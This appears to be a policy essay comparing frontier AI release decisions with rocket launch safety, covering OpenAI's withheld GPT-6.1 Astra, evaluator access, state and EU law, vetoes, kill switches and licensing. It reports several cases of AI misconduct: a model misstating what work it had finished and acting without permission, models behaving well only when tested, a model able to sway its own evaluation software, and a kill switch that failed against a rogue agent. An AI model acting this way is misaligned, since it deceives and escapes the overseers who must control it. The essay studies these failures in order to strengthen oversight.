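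In late September OpenAI again halted training of some of its most advanced models. Its announcements of these pauses use "we" throughout and don't specify who decided on them. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate would have made the final decision, and nothing published suggests that the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee forced it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had launched that month. It had planned to add the new model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, as early as October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. The new model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was worse at telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead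 without permission or tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The accounts attribute the decision to hold it back to the company, and none establishes whether Jain refused, the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release, or Altman decided on his own. This is the best example of an AI company holding back a nearly finished model, but outsiders can learn little from it about whose authority stopped the release.

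OpenAI gave up the release one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. It deserves credit for doing so with an audience waiting, as in the Crew Dragon scrub of May 2020.

Other factors made it easier for OpenAI to scrap the release. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson promised others soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Customers therefore still had a product without the upgrade. The model's faults, such as lying about having finished work, would also have annoyed paying customers. A better test of whether a company will cancel a release for safety reasons would be a model that customers would love and that is dangerous only to other people.

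Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle. OpenAI has not published a number for either, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether the next model meets the same standard or a lower one. She also said OpenAI wants its work to be safe inside the company, but sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. This suggests that a model can fall short of the standard for release and still be acceptable for employees to use.

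### How long a voluntary pause can last

The companies paused voluntarily in 2026 while their rivals were free to continue. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought that slowing down unilaterally "worsens your positioning in the race", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. This disadvantage makes the pauses better evidence of real concern, but also harder to repeat.

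Anthropic delayed the start of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic's rewritten policy would probably not have required the delay. A company can therefore do more than its rules require and later stop without breaking a promise.

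OpenAI has begun to shift the burden of proof to developers in its own rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, a full argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this standard a goal, because each new generation of models behaves in ways that are hard to predict.

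### Evaluators and auditors

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, matching a pledge by Anthropic. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff will have access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and will focus at first on training and internal use.

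The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on questions such as whether a model has tried to undermine its developers' safeguards. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They may publish what they learn from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may report the refusal.

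According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

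The list matters because objections have often started with someone who wasn't supposed to be part of the conversation, like the employee who told an OpenAI director about India. An engineer may well decide not to approach an assessor if the company will be listening.

Even if the assessors have full access, the published terms give them no power to stop a release. They can embarrass OpenAI, which helps somewhat, but Apollo has four months to do its work and OpenAI could release several models in that time.

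OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Microsoft did not sign. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Illinois has put audits into law, which makes them harder to drop. But an audit can stop a release only if the company has to wait for the result before releasing the model.

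### Governments

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act comes closer to binding the companies. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document the law requires. The law thus turns a company's own promises into legal duties, much as SpaceX's communications plan became part of its launch licence.

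The companies' promises are loose, though. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. California could punish a company that ignored its own process but would have a hard time punishing one that followed the process and reached a reckless conclusion, so the law gives companies a reason to write vague rules.

Outside the developer, the European Commission has the most power to stop a release. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If that isn't enough, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever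 is higher.

The Commission does not license models, so a company can release one without its approval. By the time officials have evidence of a serious risk, people may have been using the model for months, and if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can take back the copies. The Commission's power also covers only the EU market. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so the Commission has little control over how a company uses a model internally.

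Some of the companies are now asking for more rules. Amodei put forward legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development at the end of November 2026. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Under their plan, a company would have to show its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set capability level, InfoCom reported.

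They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

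## What carries over from launches to AI releases

Writing about AI safety often cites the Challenger accident. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) opens its section on organisational risks with it, noting that the space race had largely faded by 1986, so an organisation can make a fatal decision even without strong competition. *Reflections on safety*, on the OECD's AI website, draws on its author's years as a spacecraft test engineer, including a day at a launch console when the rocket exploded shortly after liftoff. The engineer sees the same pressure to keep moving in the race to train AI models, and the same willingness to operate something that nobody fully understands. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses Challenger to argue that ordinary safety science still applies to AI, even though the technology is new.

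*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 essay, makes the most detailed proposals. A developer would have to meet fixed safety criteria at each level of capability before moving to the next. An independent body, "analogous to a flight director", would have the power to stop the developer. Outside evaluators would get at least 60 business days with each model, three times the minimum that the EU's code of practice recommends.

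The essay's claim that Apollo never redefined a milestone under schedule pressure is too simple. In 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon instead of testing the lunar module in Earth orbit, partly because the module was late. A flight director is also an odd model for an independent body, since flight directors worked for NASA. The range officer is a much closer model.

No one writing about AI seems to argue for range safety as a model. The closest proposal is ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, which calls for governments as well as companies to be able to shut down AI systems in an emergency.

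War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* criticises comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, and quotes two experts who see nothing in the nuclear world like the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. The launch analogy has the same problem, because a customer who buys a Falcon 9 launch doesn't get a copy of the rocket. But much of the launch record is about how organisations treat someone who says no to a launch, and that part doesn't depend on the technology.

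### A release has no liftoff

A rocket is either on the pad or in flight, but an AI model usually goes to the developer's own staff first, then perhaps to selected customers, then to the public, and sometimes the developer publishes its weights. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, objected to government approval of releases on this ground in Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out*. She said many of the worst risks come from how companies use their models internally, so a barrier at release would miss them. It would also lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that outside experts can't examine.

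Launch teams don't rely on a single poll, and there is a good argument that AI companies shouldn't hold only one, on release day. Artemis II's managers decided separately whether to fuel the rocket, whether to launch it and whether to send the crew on to the Moon. An AI company could hold a poll before giving a model to its own employees, and again whenever the model is about to reach more people or gain more access.

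Dario Amodei's legislative proposals of November 2026 would put some of the checks inside the company. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait.

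A compulsory wait works like a planned hold in a countdown, since an engineer with a doubt doesn't have to ask for a delay. Its weakness is that someone still has to decide whether to proceed when the wait ends. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would set the criteria for using a model to build its successors, and who would decide that it was safe enough for that work. In Anthropic's own experiment, Anthropic sets the criteria and makes the decision.

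A poll also needs people who are each responsible for something specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 75 percent for defining how it makes go/no-go decisions and 0 percent for having a management committee on risk. That company's framework leaves the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, so a company can evidently score well on the first criterion by stating clearly that its own executives decide.

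Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes a hypothetical company that files its safety framework with a regulator and names its chief safety officer as accountable for carrying it out. Naming several people, each responsible for one question, would be closer to a launch poll. This would make it harder for a team to give an ambiguous answer like Rockwell's about the ice, but, like a launch poll, it would still miss a danger that nobody was assigned to look for.

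### Limits without a casualty figure

The FAA can limit expected casualties because engineers can estimate how often a rocket fails, where the pieces would fall and how many people live there. Nobody can make comparable estimates for a new AI model. *Reflections on safety* argues that developers don't understand these models well enough to make reliable predictions.

Risk estimates for rockets can also be badly wrong. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The flight record eventually showed that the engineers were closer, but nobody wants to wait for AI catastrophes to settle a similar disagreement.

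The lightning rules are a better model for AI than the casualty limit. A launch weather team checks the weather against limits that scientists chose in advance, without calculating the chance that the rocket will trigger lightning. An AI model could be checked in a similar way, without any estimate of how many people it might harm.

AI companies already have written limits of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are insufficient. Tech Policy Press calls such thresholds one of the only mechanisms that might make a company willing to refuse a release. A limit helps most if the company sets it before seeing the results, because afterwards everyone knows which limit would allow the release.

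One serious objection is that AI test results may be misleading. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, warned that the latest models may recognise a test, behave well to get a good score and act differently in use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Launch teams don't have this problem, because a thundercloud's charge doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it.

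The other objection is that models now help to build the tests. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* notes that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated that same model. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own measurement this way. One of the displays for the 2018 Ariane 5 flight apparently had the same weakness, because it relied on the rocket's own navigation data. The essay recommends that a separate team verify such software, using a different model or no AI at all, which seems right and not very expensive.

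A company can also postpone writing the next limit. According to the essay, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level before training models at the third. Claude Opus 4 reached the third level in May 2025, and the fourth was still undefined in April 2026.

### An officer who works for someone else

A Space Force range serves NASA, SpaceX and anyone else who launches there. If the commander refuses to let one rocket launch, the range still has other customers and the commander still has a job. An AI company's safety team depends on that one company. If the company falls behind, the team's budget shrinks and any shares its members own lose value, so they have their own reasons to want a "go" decision.

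The case for a veto outside the product team is that its holder can stop a release without having to persuade the person in charge. O'Connor and Scolese made their full case about the foam, and Griffin launched anyway. Thiokol in effect had a veto over the Challenger launch, but its managers gave it up to please NASA, their customer. The veto should therefore belong to someone the product team can't reward or punish.

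Several proposals would put someone outside the company in that position. Fortune (2026) published an argument for the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to check whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined another framework, which would require a test by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before each release. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. SpaceX's unapproved launch of June 2023 might have been legal under a similar rule.

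But without a deadline, an understaffed agency can block a product simply by being slow, which was SpaceX's complaint about the FAA. The institute suggests that the government could test models itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. This would be much like a launch range, where one body serves several competing customers and learns from all of them.

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 takes the opposite approach. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government could halt a model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other official could suspend a model.

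There is a case for involving a judge, because an official with an unchecked veto over products worth billions could use it for political ends. But the bill would make the government prove an imminent disaster, while a range officer has to show only that a limit has not been met. Thiokol's engineers faced a burden similar to the bill's before the Challenger launch, and they lost the argument.

Amodei's November proposals are much stronger than the bill. They would let the government block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not kept up. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that he would believe in the change when Anthropic lobbied for it (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

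### A release poll with one "no-go"

In a hypothetical example, a company plans to release a model on Thursday afternoon, during its developer conference. That morning the release manager polls five people.

| Position | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Are the tests for dangerous abilities complete? | Go |
| Safeguards | Does the filter block at least 99 percent of 2,000 test requests for help with cyberattacks? | No-go |
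| Security | Is the protection of the weights up to the company's standard? | Go |
| Incident response | Can staff withdraw the model within an hour? | Go |
| Product | Is the service ready for customers? | Go |

The filter blocked 1,968 of 2,000 requests (98.4 percent) and let 32 through, more than the limit of 20. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since a filter with a true miss rate of 1 percent would let through 32 or more less than one time in a hundred. Repairing the filter would take ten days.

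But an automated grader scored the answers, and it may have counted some harmless ones as dangerous. Checking the 32 by hand would take two days. If at least 12 are harmless, the filter met the limit and the "no-go" was a mistake.

If the head of safeguards can only escalate an objection, it goes to the chief executive. The head of product replies that 98.4 is close to 99 and that a rival is about to announce something. If the chief executive sides with product, as people in that position often do, the release goes ahead. If the head of safeguards has a binding veto, the release waits while staff check the grader.

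| | The filter really falls short | The grader was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation right, objection overruled | Released on time with a filter that misses 60 percent more requests than the limit allows | Released on time, no harm done |
| Binding veto | Released ten days late with a repaired filter | Released two days late for nothing |

Which is better depends on how often the refusals are right and how much harm a leaky filter does. Say each day of delay costs the company $5 million, and half of all such refusals are justified. Waiting then costs $30 million on average:

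0.5 × 10 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 × 5 = 30

Releasing without checking does, on average, half the harm of a leaky filter, because the filter is fine half the time. Waiting is therefore better for everyone taken together if a leaky filter would do more than $60 million of harm.

If the company would pay only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, overruling the objection benefits the company as long as the harm is below $600 million. For harm between $60 million and $600 million, an honest and careful chief executive who considered only the company's interests would overrule a refusal that the public would want to stand. This seems a better argument for a binding veto than the idea that executives are reckless.

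Now suppose only one in ten of the head of safeguards' refusals is justified. Waiting costs $14 million on average, which is still worthwhile if a leaky filter would do more than $140 million of harm. But if nobody may recheck the grader and every refusal delays the release by the full ten days, waiting costs $50 million, and the harm has to exceed $500 million. So a veto works much better with a quick way to find out that a refusal was mistaken. The range had such a check before Artemis II, in the test of its destruct link.

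None of this helps if the chief executive can lower the limit to 98 percent on Thursday morning. The company would need something like the shuttle's ban on last-minute changes to critical limits, but lasting much longer than five minutes.

### What a delay costs

The $5 million a day represents a cost of delay that launch teams rarely face. When bad weather postpones a communications satellite's launch, the owner still wants it in orbit the next day. An AI developer recovers a large part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. If that period lasts four months, a ten-day delay takes up about 8 percent of it. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

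Because of the race, people can also argue that going ahead is safer, since waiting lets less careful companies lead. Kaplan used this argument to defend Anthropic's new policy. Range officers don't face it, because delaying one company's rocket doesn't make anyone else's more dangerous. The argument may sometimes be true, but every company in the race can make it, including the less careful ones.

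A rule that covers every developer would weaken the competitive pressure to release. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* argues for making its 60-day minimum law for this reason. Developers can also respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi urged Anthropic in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* to postpone its next large models until about the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models by the end of November. Anthropic's stated reason was that its safeguards needed to improve, so the pause isn't good evidence that one company's restraint produces another's.

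An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which he thinks would preserve a lead big enough for US companies to slow down. If that fails, the pressure to overrule a refusal will return, on national security grounds.

### Stopping a model after release

A developer's stop mechanism is better than a destruct command in one respect. Switching off a model that runs on the developer's own computers drops no wreckage, and the developer can switch it on again. US export restrictions forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and it restored access on 1 July. The officers at Kourou in 2018 had no reversible way to stop the rocket, so someone with the power to suspend a model has less reason to hesitate than they did.

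Practice is also much cheaper for AI developers. No launch company can blow up enough rockets to prove by testing alone that its destruct system is reliable, but an AI developer could run 3,000 shutdown drills on simulated agents.

Drills only help if they resemble the emergency, as Starship's late break-up in 2023 showed. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue AI agent. If a model can tell a drill from the real thing, 3,000 successful drills may show very little. The Apollo essay suggests testing against a model that is trying to defeat the test, and planning a response to each way the test could fail.

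Current mechanisms also have limited reach. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer company's whole account. It works on what goes through the operator's own system, but it can't recall what users have already made with a model's help, such as a working cyberattack.

Publishing a model's weights is the part of an AI release that most resembles liftoff because, as Just Security points out, nobody can withdraw them afterwards. But a range safety officer can still end a rocket's flight, and nobody can do the equivalent with published weights. It would make sense to hold the strictest go/no-go poll before publishing weights, and to require evidence that the model is acceptable even after strangers have removed its safeguards.

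In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed something closer to a destruct receiver, an AI chip that would run only with valid authorisation, Axios reported. Withdrawing that authorisation would cut off the computing power. The think tank accepts that today's versions would need hardening against attempts to get round them. Copies of a model could also run on older chips.

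### A licence to release

A company can't launch a rocket until it has a licence, so refusal is the default. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, suggested that AI models might go through a process before release "just like an FDA drug", Politico reported. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that this would create a false sense of security, since laboratory tests can't cover all the ways people will use a general-purpose technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute added a legal objection that rocket companies can't raise. If a model's output counts as speech, requiring approval before release may violate the First Amendment's ban on prior restraint.

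Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry far more about AI than Chilson does, but they start from a similar premise. According to Common Dreams, they argue that approving models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that companies would carry on as before with an official stamp of approval.

The disagreement is about what a test can establish. A model that passes may still be dangerous, so a licence can't certify that it is safe. But breaking a written limit is a reason to stop a release, and a licensing agency can act on it. A launch weather officer's "go" likewise means only that no limit is violated, and the lightning rules have still worked well. The danger Chilson describes is real if the public takes a licence to mean more than that.

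Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a different case against model-by-model approval, arguing that regulation should often focus on a developer's overall conduct, including how it protects its algorithms and watches for insider sabotage. The FAA has moved partway in this direction with its broader Part 450 licences. Licensing the developer would also cover internal use, which licensing each release would miss. But it would be a weaker check on any particular model, unless the licence required a go/no-go poll and let the regulator see the answers.

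The United States has already stopped models without a licensing system. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on a process for companies to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the process ran for its first eight weeks without published criteria or defined timelines, and that the White House planned to keep the framework secret. The export order that took Anthropic's models offline fell within those weeks. Third Way, a think tank that wants compulsory review, argues that the government therefore already has a standing veto, and that decisions to block a model should be reversible and have time limits.

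A secret limit has most of the disadvantages of a veto and few of the advantages of a launch criterion, because developers can't prepare to meet it and an official can change it under pressure without anyone noticing. De Mooy's alternative comes from export controls, under which the government has long published the encryption strength that triggers a review while keeping its assessment methods classified. Under a similar rule for AI, companies would know which abilities count against a model but not the exact test. Keeping the test secret would also make it harder to train a model to pass it.
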